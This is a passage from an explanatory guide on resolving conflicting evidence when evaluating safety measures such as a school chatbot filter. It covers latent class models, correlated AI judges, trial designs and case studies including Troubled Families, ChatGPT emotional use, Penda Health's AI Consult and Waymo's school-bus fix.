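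Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain when there is enough information to do this. Three yes-or-no sources can produce eight patterns of answers, from three yeses to three noes. The total number of cases is fixed, so once seven of the counts are known the eighth follows. There are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Each pattern gives an equation. For three yeses, with *π* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, it is:

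*P(yes, yes, yes) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)*

As with capture-recapture, this only works if the sources are independent. Here that means a source is no more or less likely to miss a harmful conversation when another source misses it, and no more or less likely to flag a harmless one when another source flags it.

Two sources are enough if they cover two populations with different prevalences, as the statisticians Hui and Walter showed. There are then six unknowns (two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities) and three free counts in each population. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives their general rule for *R* sources and *S* populations:

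*S ≥ R / (2^(R − 1) − 1)*

Hui and Walter's method requires each source to have the same error rates in both populations. The months before and after a filter's introduction may not meet this requirement, because the filter can lower the detector's sensitivity. Two groups of schools in the same month would be a safer choice, provided that their rates of harm differ. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the rates are similar.

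Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for cases where several people label the same items. It starts with a rough answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate each person's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The schools cannot use an anonymous survey for this kind of study, because every source has to judge the same conversations. Suppose instead that they pick 1,000 conversations on sensitive topics and get a yes or no on each from the detector, a teacher and the pupil concerned. In this invented sample, 200 conversations are harmful. In half of these the harm is obvious and each source catches 90% of it. In the other half it is subtle and each source catches 10%. No source flags a harmless conversation. On average, all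 three sources would flag 73 conversations, exactly two would flag 27, exactly one would flag 27, and none would flag 873.

A statistician who fitted the model for independent errors to these counts would get the following:

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 200 | 103 |
| Sensitivity of each source | 50% | 89% |
| Specificity of each source | 100% | 99% |

The estimates are badly wrong, although they reproduce all the counts exactly. The model estimates seven unknowns from seven counts, so no data remain to test its fit. The sources agree about the obvious cases, and this agreement raises the model's estimates of their accuracy.

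*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often work in similar ways, or all become more sensitive when the disease is severe, and that ignoring this can bias the estimates. Statisticians can add a term for the dependence between two tests, but each term adds an unknown, so they then need another source, another population or a justified assumption, such as that one source never raises false alarms. In a Bayesian analysis, they can also supply outside knowledge about likely error rates. Lewis and Torgerson insist that anyone who does this be able to defend the choice, because it may strongly influence the result. For the schools, having a specialist read some of the 873 unflagged conversations would probably be more useful.

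### How many sources an agreement is worth

When several sources have equally large errors, averaging them reduces the random part of the error, but less so if they tend to err together. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would give the same reduction. For *k* sources whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is:

*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)*

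For three sources with errors that correlate at 0.6, the formula gives 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. Adding more sources of the same kind would help very little, because the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The formula also covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every source uses a definition of harm that leaves out dependence on the chatbot, averaging the sources will not correct the omission.

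*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to language models that grade text. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a simulation of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

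Methods like Dawid and Skene's closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and correlations may be lower on clearer tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models compared pairs of chatbot answers. The average correlation was 0.21, which still made the ten judges equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors.

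An operator who wants a second opinion on its detector will therefore gain less from another language model than from a source that makes different errors, such as a pupil's own account. But surveys and staff reports can share errors too. In the school example, a head teacher might count them as two votes against the log's one. If teachers warned pupils about harmful replies after their training, both counts could rise for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the two votes would be worth 1.25 independent votes.

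### Causes of disagreement and how to check them

Several causes can operate at once, so confirming one doesn't rule out the others. Chance is the easiest to assess. Staff reports rose from 12 to 30 a month, an increase of 18. If reports arrive at random, the 95% interval for that increase is about 5 to 31, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

| Cause of disagreement | Check that would detect it | Does it apply to the school example? |
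|---|---|---|
| Different construct | Convert the sources to a common unit, for example by counting the pupils in the log who saw at least one flagged reply | Yes. The log counts replies, the survey counts pupils, and staff count problems that reach them |
| Different population | Compare pupils who answered the survey with all pupils on age and use of the chatbot | Possibly, if pupils who met harmful replies were more likely to answer |
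| Different period | Sort all records by the date of the event and compare the same weeks | Possibly, if staff filed late reports or pupils recalled older events |
| Different threshold | Have pupils, staff and the detector rate the same sample replies in both periods | Probably. Training may have led staff to report milder cases, and pupils' standards may have risen through reference bias |
| Incentive | Have an outsider recount a random sample, and look for a jump when a bonus or penalty starts | Possibly. The supplier runs the detector and wants to keep its customers |
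| Effect of the measure on the measurement | Read a random sample of unflagged replies after the filter goes live | Probably. The filter may remove the replies that the detector recognises and leave the rest |
| Chance | Calculate an interval for the change in each source | Yes for the survey, but it is an unlikely explanation for the staff reports |

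## Evaluations designed to collect all three sources

The log, survey and staff figures in the school example are hard to compare partly because nobody planned to compare them. An evaluator who plans the comparison in advance can collect all three from the same people, over the same weeks, using the same definition of harm. This approach is an example of *triangulation*, which means studying one question with several sources or methods that have different errors.

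*Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs* (Greene, Caracelli and Graham, 1989) distinguishes several reasons for combining methods, two of which evaluators easily confuse. In *corroboration*, two methods measure the same thing, such as when a detector and a human reader judge the same replies, and a match makes both results more believable. This works best if the methods have different biases and neither method's results influence the other's. In *complementarity*, the methods measure different sides of a subject, such as the number of harmful replies and whether pupils say in a survey that they trust the chatbot, so there is no reason to expect a match. Evaluators should decide which purpose each comparison serves before collecting any data.

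### Parallel, sequential and nested collection

In a parallel design, evaluators collect all the sources at once. The schools might survey pupils, gather staff reports and sample the log in the same two weeks of March. That makes the sources easy to compare, but if evaluators find something unexpected in the log, it is too late to change the survey.

A sequential design leaves time to use findings from one source when collecting another. If the flagged replies were mostly about dieting, the schools could add questions about it to the next survey. But the company may update its model in the meantime, and then the log and the survey would describe different systems.

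In a nested design, evaluators apply a labor-intensive method to a small part of what a less demanding one covers. For example, the detector checks every reply, and a person reads a few thousand of them. Nesting combines well with parallel collection.

Evaluators learn much more if they can link the sources person by person. Suppose that 5% of pupils report a harmful reply and the log shows flagged replies for 5% of pupils. The rates match, but the two groups could contain entirely different pupils, and evaluators can't tell without an identifier shared by both sources. Linking requires consent, which some people refuse, so the linked sample is smaller than either source and may be less typical. The sources also need a common unit and time window, such as the number of pupils affected in the same two weeks.

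### What randomisation can't fix

If a lottery decides who gets a safety measure, the groups with and without it differ at first only by chance. The group without it then shows what would have happened to the others had they not received it, which adding more sources cannot show. But the measure may later change people's reporting habits, which the lottery makes comparable only at the start.

Suppose the filter shows a notice whenever it blocks a reply and invites the pupil to tell a teacher. If incidents fall to 40% of their level in the comparison schools and the share of incidents reported doubles, reports fall to 80% of the comparison level. Even a perfectly randomised trial that counted reports would then show a 20% fall when incidents had fallen by 60%, and a larger trial would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

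*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes other common difficulties in trials of AI, drawing on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to AI affects human performance. The experts' concerns included models that change during the study, participants whose expectations affect the result, and people in the comparison group who get access to the AI anyway. The proposed remedies include fixed versions of a model and phased rollouts.

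Evaluators can reduce the reporting problem by having outsiders judge the outcome without knowing who had the measure. Official records can help too, if the measure doesn't change what officials write down.

### The Troubled Families evaluation

In April 2012 the British government launched a £448 million programme to "turn around" 120,000 families in England with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. A key worker typically coordinated help for the whole family. The government paid councils up to £4,000 per family, partly in advance and partly when the council reported that the family had met set targets. By the councils' figures, nearly all the families met the targets. In June 2015 the prime minister, David Cameron, called the programme a success, according to Civil Service World's *Leaked report casts doubt on Troubled Families programme*.

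The government had also commissioned an independent evaluation, led by the consultancy Ecorys. Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016) brought its parts together in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*.

For the largest part of the evaluation, Bewley, George and colleagues (2016, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*) obtained records from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the families, and linked them to national data on benefits, employment, schooling, social care and crime. The comparison group was families that fell just short of qualifying. They used *propensity score matching*, which estimates each family's chance of joining the programme from its recorded characteristics and compares families with similar chances.

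Purdon and Bryson (2016), in *Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, analysed a separate survey in ten council areas. Interviewers questioned 495 families about nine months after they joined the programme and 314 that were about to join or had just joined. The original plan was to compare participants with families that had qualified nine months earlier and were still waiting, but councils couldn't identify such families. The analysts instead matched the two interviewed groups on background, health, work history and past convictions.

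| Outcome | Source | Programme families | Matched comparison | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 18 months | Records | 45.3% | 45.3% | No |
| Adults in work after 18 months | Records | 40.7% | 43.6% | No |
| Adults cautioned or convicted in months 7 to 18 | Records | 8.7% | 7.8% | No |
| Children absent for at least 15% of school time | Records | 20.3% | 21.2% | No |
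| Children in care after 12 months | Records | 3.1% | 4.8% | Yes |
| No official action over anti-social behaviour in the past three months | Survey | 84% | 86% | No |
| Kept up with bills in the past three months | Survey | 79% | 79% | No |
| Say they are managing well financially | Survey | 69% | 59% | Yes |
| Confident that their worst problems are behind them | Survey | 68% | 52% | Yes |

The records and the survey both show almost no difference in work, crime or school attendance. They corroborate each other because the researchers used different families, councils and methods for each. The conflict is within the survey, where families felt more confident and better off but were no more likely to have paid their bills.

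This confidence might be an early sign of change. It might also resemble the gratitude of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study, who valued a programme that had not kept them out of trouble. Or the order of the questions might explain it. As Purdon and Bryson acknowledge, interviewers asked programme families about their key worker just before asking how they felt about the future. Most of these families liked their key worker, so the questions may have put them in a good mood, and the comparison families were not asked any like them. Asking about the future first would have removed this doubt.

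Interviewers also spoke to staff in 20 councils over three years and to programme coordinators in another 50. Staff described changes that neither the records nor the survey could show well, including more family workers, better data systems and closer cooperation between some agencies. They also complained that payment by results created perverse incentives. The changes they described may have been real and worthwhile, but they were an early step towards improving families' lives.

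The interviews were most useful for explaining the councils' success rate. Families moved in and out of trouble without help, and a council could claim payment once a family had a good enough spell. Some councils reportedly looked back through a wider pool of families for results they could claim. A programme with no effect could therefore report near-total success. For example, if an unaided family had a 40% chance of a good enough spell in any half-year (an invented figure), independent of its other half-years, 95% of families would have had at least one after three years.

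*The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, a summary by NIESR, the research institute that analysed the records, therefore finds no necessary contradiction between the two results. The councils counted every family that improved, while the evaluators estimated how many more families improved than would have without the programme. The payment rules deducted a sixth for improvements that would have happened anyway, but that figure was based on employment schemes and didn't account for the natural ups and downs in truancy and crime.

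### The case for the programme

The evaluation had serious weaknesses. Councils' data were often incomplete, and Bewley and colleagues had to assume that anyone missing from the employment records was out of work. The matching was poor for school absence and youth offending. About 70% of the surveyed families were still in the programme when interviewed. Some comparison families may also have received similar help, which would hide an effect. Bewley and colleagues therefore warned against treating their results alone as conclusive proof of no impact.

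But the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects, and Day and colleagues pointed out that even modest early progress towards work was missing. Families who received more intensive help did no better, although this is weaker evidence because they probably started with worse problems.

In August 2016, after the findings leaked, an official told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the government was holding back the report because of what it contained. The department denied this and said no final report existed yet. When the evaluation came out that October, the department said in *The first Troubled Families Programme an overview* that its next evaluation would address the limitations of the first and follow families for five years.

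The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) covered an expanded programme for up to 400,000 families, with broader entry criteria. It also compared participants with a matched group, but followed them for up to 24 months. Between 19 and 24 months after joining, 1.7% of children in the programme were in care, compared with 2.5% in the matched group. Custodial sentences were also less common in the programme than in the matched group, at 0.5% compared with 0.8% among young people and 1.2% compared with 1.6% among adults. The ministry estimated that each pound spent produced £2.28 in benefits.

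Key workers were also positive about the programme, and 90% of those surveyed said it helped families avoid statutory intervention. The ministry considered this consistent with the fall in the use of care. The figures only partly match the survey, because child protection plans, another statutory intervention, were more common among programme families for part of the first 18 months, and the share of children officially classed as in need did not differ. The ministry suggests that key workers may have kept children out of care by uncovering problems early, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the figures.

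The later evaluation's better result does not show that the first was wrong, because the programme, the families and the follow-up period had changed. The ministry was also judging its own programme, although with advice from outside experts. Comparison families may have had other services, and the evaluation had no results on school absence. A reduction in the number of children in care seems the most plausible benefit, since the first evaluation also found one. However, Bewley and colleagues tested several hundred possible effects in that evaluation, so some would look significant by chance, and they did not consider any of the effects they found robust.

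### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab collected logs, survey answers and trial data on whether people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) studies the chatbot itself rather than a safety measure, but its design would suit either.

The researchers first ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The researchers also compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's spoken mode with a random sample of its other users, and 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short survey.

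The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom only 981 finished. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, practical or freely chosen conversations each day.

| Question | Logs | Survey | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is emotional use widespread? | No. Most heavy users rarely showed any given sign, but a few did so in over half of their conversations | Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend | Emotional signs were more common among people who used it longest |
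| How different are the heaviest users? | More emotional signs of every kind, and more than twice as many of some | Slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend | More dependence and less contact with other people |
| Is voice more emotional than text? | Yes. Most signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations | Not comparable, since both groups used voice | Mixed. ChatGPT's own messages showed more emotional signs in text |

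The sources are most consistent in showing that a small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use. An operator that adds a safeguard for these people should therefore measure them separately. If the safeguard halves dependence among 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest, the overall average will fall by far less than half unless those 2% account for nearly all the dependence.

The survey answers also matched the logs when the researchers linked them. People who described ChatGPT as a friend had more emotional conversations. But the linked analysis covered only about 400 people, a tenth of those who answered the survey, because the classifiers required users whose conversations were mostly in English.

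The disagreement about voice is the best argument for the trial. On the ordinary service, people choose how to talk to ChatGPT, and those who want company may prefer to speak. The trial assigned the mode at random, and the large difference in favour of voice disappeared. The comparison is not exact, because the classifiers judged whole conversations on the ordinary service and single messages in the trial. Still, someone with only the logs could easily have concluded that voice caused a difference that came from who chose to use it.

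The trial provides weaker evidence about the effects of heavy use. The researchers didn't assign how long participants used ChatGPT, so those who used it more may have been lonelier to begin with. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that voice users did better than text users on loneliness and dependence. But using voice may affect how long people talk, in which case the adjustment can introduce a bias that random assignment had removed.

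The study also had no group without a chatbot. Participants ended the month less lonely but also less sociable, and either change could have happened without ChatGPT. The study first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so its baseline includes any dependence that developed in the first few days. More than 60% of recruits did not finish, so even the randomised comparisons need some caution.

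### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that looks for mistakes while a clinician is treating a patient. It sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, 57 in all, while 49 worked without it.

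For clinicians without access, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, checking their notes and logging its alerts without showing them. Penda could therefore use the logs to compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts, so many were ignoring them. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the alerts often arrived too late to be useful, which helped explain why. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially.

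An indicator becomes less trustworthy, though, once managers rank people on it. A clinician could clear a red alert by improving the notes without changing the treatment. The study therefore had 108 physicians rate 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool or that the study was about a tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits.

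This is much stronger evidence than the alert rate, but the physicians also had only the written record. They found 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, and some of that reduction may reflect clinicians writing down questions they would have asked anyway. The lottery can't correct for this, because the tool changed how people kept records. Treatment errors are less affected, since a prescription is a direct record of what the clinician did.

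When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians rated the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model inside the tool, so GPT-4.1 may give higher ratings to the sort of notes the tool encourages, which makes the physicians' figures safer to rely on.

All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. They knew they had the tool, and their managers had been encouraging them to use it. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the most enthusiastic clinicians had improved the most. Penda's safety reports contained no cases of harm caused by the tool's advice. That is mildly reassuring, though voluntary reports in hospitals miss most harm.

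It is unclear whether the tool helped patients, the users whose health it is meant to protect. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. With about 7,900 and 7,300 answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.1. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and accounting for this would make the interval somewhat wider. The data are compatible with a cut of about a quarter in the share of patients not feeling better, and also with no benefit.

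This doesn't contradict the physicians. Most people with minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician writes, so even a real fall in errors may barely change the share who feel better after eight days. A trial would need about 24,000 answers per group, three times as many as Penda had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a percentage point. Without such a trial, the evidence supports the claim that AI Consult reduces errors in written records and probably in treatment, but not the claim that patients recover better. An independent trial would be especially valuable because OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

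### A staggered start in the 40 schools

The school example has no counterfactual because every school got the filter at the same time. Suppose the schools could start again. They could divide into four groups of ten and draw lots for the order in which the groups switch the filter on:

| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 | Weeks 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Shadow | On | On | On | On |
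| Group B | Shadow | Shadow | On | On | On |
| Group C | Shadow | Shadow | Shadow | On | On |
| Group D | Shadow | Shadow | Shadow | Shadow | On |

This is a *stepped-wedge* design. Every school eventually gets the filter, which makes it easier to persuade them to wait, and until week 25 some schools are still without it. In the simplest analysis:

*harm in a school in a period = usual level for that school + change common to all schools + effect of the filter, if it is on + chance*

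The second term accounts for exams, news stories and anything else that affects all the schools equally. If the company has to update the underlying model, it should do so in every school on the same day. The lottery matters because, without one, organisers tend to start with the most urgent cases, as some councils seem to have done in the Troubled Families Programme, so early starters differ from late ones.

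All staff would complete training in incident reporting before week 1. At the end of each period, the schools would ask the same 1,500 pupils about the previous two weeks, and ask permission to link their answers to their conversations. An outside researcher would hold the linking key, because pupils may answer less frankly if teachers can see who said what.

In weeks 13 to 18, half the schools have the filter, so the survey would compare about 750 pupils who have it with about 750 who don't. If 6% of pupils without the filter report a harmful reply, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. If pupils in the same school give similar enough answers, the margin could be half as wide again, or 3.6 points. A 60% fall in reports would also be 3.6 points, so it would be barely detectable. The schools would need to combine results from all five periods, and should ask each pupil how many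 harmful replies they saw.

Human reviewers could measure the harm more precisely, but harmful replies are too rare for them to find many in a simple random sample. The company could first select replies to pupils' questions on sensitive subjects such as dieting, sex or self-harm. Suppose these make up 2% of all replies and contain all of the 37.5 harmful replies per 100,000 expected without the filter. Reviewers who read 4,000 of the selected replies from each set of schools would expect to find 75 harmful ones without the filter and 30 with it, if the filter removes 60% of them. The difference of 45 would have a margin of error of about 20, or somewhat more after accounting for similarities within schools.

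The reviewers shouldn't know which schools have the filter, so someone would first remove dates, school names and the filter's notices. The reviewers would also judge a sample of blocked replies, mixed with replies that the filter would have blocked in schools where it ran in shadow mode. This would show how often the filter blocks something harmless or helpful.

Selecting replies by subject can miss harmful ones, because pupils may learn to disguise their questions. If reviewers read 20,000 of the remaining replies and found nothing harmful, the true rate among all the remaining replies could still be 15 per 100,000. Reviewers could also use the linked survey to read the recent conversations of every pupil who reported a harmful reply and of a similar number who didn't, again without knowing which pupils had reported one. Some of the harm they found would be of kinds that neither the detector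 nor the list of sensitive subjects covers.

The schools should decide in advance how large a fall would count as success, and plan to estimate the effect separately for the first six weeks of filtering and for later weeks. If pupils gradually learn to get round the filter, a single average would hide the decline in its effect. Pupils may also pass tricks on to friends at schools where the filter has only just started, which would make its early effect there look smaller. Because every school has the filter by week 25, the design is poorly suited to measuring harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on the chatbot. To measure those, some schools would have to wait at least a year for the filter.

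## Investigating a conflict case by case

Operators usually discover a conflict when the safety measure is already running everywhere, and few can go back and assign it at random. They have to explain the conflict from the records they have and any they can still collect. Investigators may know the usual causes of disagreement, such as sources that cover different periods or use different thresholds, but they still need a way to decide which one applies.

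### Six checks from a trial of welfare advice

In *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) investigated conflicting findings from a pilot trial in Newcastle upon Tyne. A welfare rights officer visited people aged 60 or over at home, worked out which state benefits they could claim and helped them apply. The researchers randomly assigned 126 people to get this advice at once or six months later, and used standard questionnaires to measure their health, mood, social support and finances. They also interviewed 25 of the participants at length.

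The questionnaires showed almost no effect. The only statistically significant difference at six months was a small fall in financial vulnerability among those who had already received the advice. But in the interviews, the 14 people who had gained money described large benefits, such as better food, paid bills, transport to see friends and "peace of mind". The researchers finished both analyses before comparing them. They then made six checks, which would also work for the school filter.

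| Check | Result in Newcastle | Equivalent in the schools |
|---|---|---|
| Do the methods answer different questions? | Yes. The questionnaires measured health and well-being, and the interviewers asked what difference the money made | The log counts replies and the survey counts pupils |
| Is each study sound? | The trial could detect only large effects, and many people had only just begun to receive money | Check the detector's errors and the survey's margin of error |
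| Did both cover similar people? | Nearly. Interviewees were slightly older and more often had a long-term illness | Compare the pupils who answered with all pupils |
| Do more data change the result? | No. Both results held at 24 months | Repeat the survey and read a sample of unflagged replies |
| Did the measure work as planned? | Not quite. 75 of the 126 had received benefits before the study | Find out whether any school already had a filter or switched the new one off |
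| Do the outcomes match? | No. The questionnaires missed independence and relief from money worries | Ask pupils about the kinds of reply that the filter is meant to stop |

Moffatt and colleagues blamed the conflict largely on the mismatch in outcomes. There was no conflict on physical health, because the interviewees themselves did not expect money to cure their illnesses.

Timing and dilution probably mattered as well. Just over 40% of participants gained money, and 14% of those eligible for it had received none by the first follow-up after their assessment. If only money made a difference, the average effect across all participants would have been little more than a third of the effect on someone who had it. Those who had been paid got the money only two months before that follow-up, on average. By the second round of interviews, all but one of the interviewees had been receiving benefits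 for 17 to 31 months.

The researchers declined to say which result was correct. That is reasonable for a study of how money affects older people's lives, but a council deciding whether to pay for the advice has to decide what it wants the advice to achieve. If the aim is better physical health, neither source supports the advice. If the aim is to relieve hardship, the interviews are encouraging, though they can't show how people would have managed without the advice. The 24-month results can't show this either, because the comparison group had also received the advice by then.

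### Agreement, partial agreement, silence and dissonance

Sources seldom conflict on everything, so it helps to compare them one finding at a time. Farmer and colleagues developed a procedure for this called the *triangulation protocol*, which O'Cathain and colleagues recommended in 2010. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* lists its six steps. Investigators write down the main findings from each source, code how well the sources agree on each finding, and assess the overall agreement. They then note which topics only one source covers, compare their coding with each other, and show the results to the people involved.

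There are four codes, which *Protocol for a mixed methods process evaluation for a randomised controlled trial* defines. *Agreement* means consistent findings, and *partial agreement* means some overlap along with differences or gaps. *Dissonance* means that findings contradict each other, and *silence* means that a source has no information on the point. In the school example, with some further invented details, the coding might look like this:

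| Finding | Log | Pupil survey | Staff reports | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some harmful replies still reach pupils | 16 flags per 100,000 | 7% met one | 30 a month | Agreement |
| Harmful replies about self-harm are rarer | Flags down 80% | Not asked | Down from 3 to 2 a month | Partial agreement |
| Harmful replies of all kinds are rarer | Flags down 60% | No clear change | Up from 12 to 30 a month | Dissonance |
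| Some pupils now use another chatbot | Not recorded | 20 pupils mention it | Not mentioned | Silence in two sources |

The log and the staff reports still disagree about harm in general but no longer about self-harm, so the investigator should look at what else staff are reporting. It is also useful to note what staff don't report, because a head teacher might otherwise take the absence of staff reports about other chatbots as evidence that pupils don't use them.

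O'Cathain and colleagues also suggested "following a thread", according to *Methodologic and Data-Analysis Triangulation in Case Studies*. An investigator picks a theme from one source and looks for it in the others. If staff often mention dieting, for example, she could search the log for conversations about food and reread pupils' comments on the same subject.

The codes depend heavily on the wording of the findings. All three sources would support the statement "the chatbot still causes problems", which is true but too vague to be useful. Investigators should therefore write specific statements before they start coding, and have at least two people code them separately. The protocol sorts conflicts but does not explain them.

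### Tracing what happened

Evaluators can use contribution analysis and process tracing to look for explanations when there is no comparison group. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed *contribution analysis* around 2000. The evaluator sets out how the measure should work, step by step, gathers evidence on each link between steps, and writes down the best case that the measure contributed to the result. She then looks for the weakest link and the strongest rival explanation, collects more evidence on both, and revises her account.

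For the school filter, the log is good evidence that the filter runs and blocks harmful replies. The conflict is about whether pupils see fewer harmful replies as a result, so counting blocked replies for another month would not help resolve it.

Contribution analysis can support a claim that the filter probably helped, but not an estimate of how much. An evaluator can easily write a plausible account of almost any result, so the method's reliability depends on how rigorously she tries to disprove her own account.

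*Process tracing* makes that attempt more systematic. Investigators treat a single case as a detective would and ask what traces each explanation should have left. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of test:

- In a *hoop test*, failure rules a hypothesis out but success proves little. If training caused the rise in staff reports, the rise can't have begun before the training.
- In a *smoking-gun test*, success nearly proves a hypothesis but failure does little damage. Suppose a staff report describes a pupil who met the filter, reworded her question and got dangerous advice, and the log contains that conversation. Harm has then certainly got past the filter at least once.
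- A *doubly decisive* test would confirm one hypothesis and rule out its rivals. Such tests are rare.
- A *straw in the wind* only shifts the balance slightly, such as a teacher's remark that pupils seem more upset than last term.

One conversation that the filter missed shows that the filter can fail, but not that such failures account for 18 extra reports a month. To show that, the investigator would have to trace most of the new reports in the same way.

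### Putting odds on two explanations

Most evidence falls somewhere between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun. *Bayesian updating* is a way to combine such evidence by asking how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another:

*new odds of H1 against H2 = old odds × (probability of the evidence if H1 is true / its probability if H2 is true)*

In the school example, H1 is that staff report more because they were trained, and H2 is that harm has moved to forms the filter misses. Suppose we change the example so that only half of the 40 schools had trained their staff, and reports rose only in those schools. The investigator starts with even odds. This pattern is likely under H1, so she gives it a probability of 0.8. Under H2, reports should have risen at every school, because they all have the filter. But untrained staff might not recognise the new harms, so she gives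 the pattern a probability of 0.2 rather than zero. The odds become 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour of H1, which now has a probability of 80%.

She then reads the new reports and finds that many concern problems outside the filter's definition of harm, such as a pupil confiding only in the chatbot. She gives this finding a probability of 0.3 under H1 and 0.7 under H2. The odds in favour of H1 fall to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. Training is still the more likely explanation, but not by enough to ignore the other.

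This calculation multiplies the two pieces of evidence, which assumes they are independent under each hypothesis. If the training had taught staff to watch for emotional dependence, such reports would be just as likely under H1 as under H2, and H1 would stay at 80%. The investigator should read the training slides before settling on 0.3.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, although staff may well report more and harm may also have moved. Suppose she adds this combination as H3, gives each of the three hypotheses a starting probability of one third, and assigns the two pieces of evidence probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 under H3. H3 then becomes the most probable at about 53%, with H1 at about 30% and H2 at about 18%.

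### Where the probabilities come from

The best source is a record of similar cases. If ten other schools had trained their staff without adding a filter, the investigator could see how often reports rose and what they were about. Such records are rare, so she will usually have to ask people who know the schools. Before they see the evidence, they should answer separately and give their reasons. Someone who already knows that reports rose only in trained schools can easily believe they would have expected it.

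Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so experts can estimate how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. They should give a range, because the result can be sensitive to the inputs. If the first pair of probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the final probability of H1 would have been 39% instead of 63%. If the investigator had started by giving H1 30% instead of 50%, it would have been 42%. Since a modest change of opinion can push the result below 50%, the investigator should collect more evidence before treating it as a finding.

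She should also include evidence that she looked for and did not find. If she counts only the findings that fit her preferred hypothesis, her calculated confidence in it will rise whether or not it is true.

Sometimes the probabilities come from sampling theory and personal judgement matters much less, as when investigators read a random sample of 20,000 unflagged replies. If the detector's sensitivity is still 0.8, they have a 0.4% chance of finding three or more harmful replies and a 74% chance of finding none. If harm has moved and the sensitivity has fallen to 0.2, those chances are 86% and 0.8%.

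If H1 corresponds to the first case and H2 to the second, finding three or more harmful replies would lower the probability of H1 from 63% to below 1%, and finding none would raise it above 99%. The test is therefore close to doubly decisive, and the result would be much the same if the investigator had started at 30% or 70%. One or two harmful replies would be less clear, because they might mean that the filter has removed the cases the detector recognises, without any new kinds of harm.

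### Waymo's school bus fix

In Waymo's dispute with the Austin school district, the operator's claims conflicted with an outside record. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo traced its cars' passing of school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo linked to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing "increased rates" of such passes, and on 30 October a company committee approved the fix.

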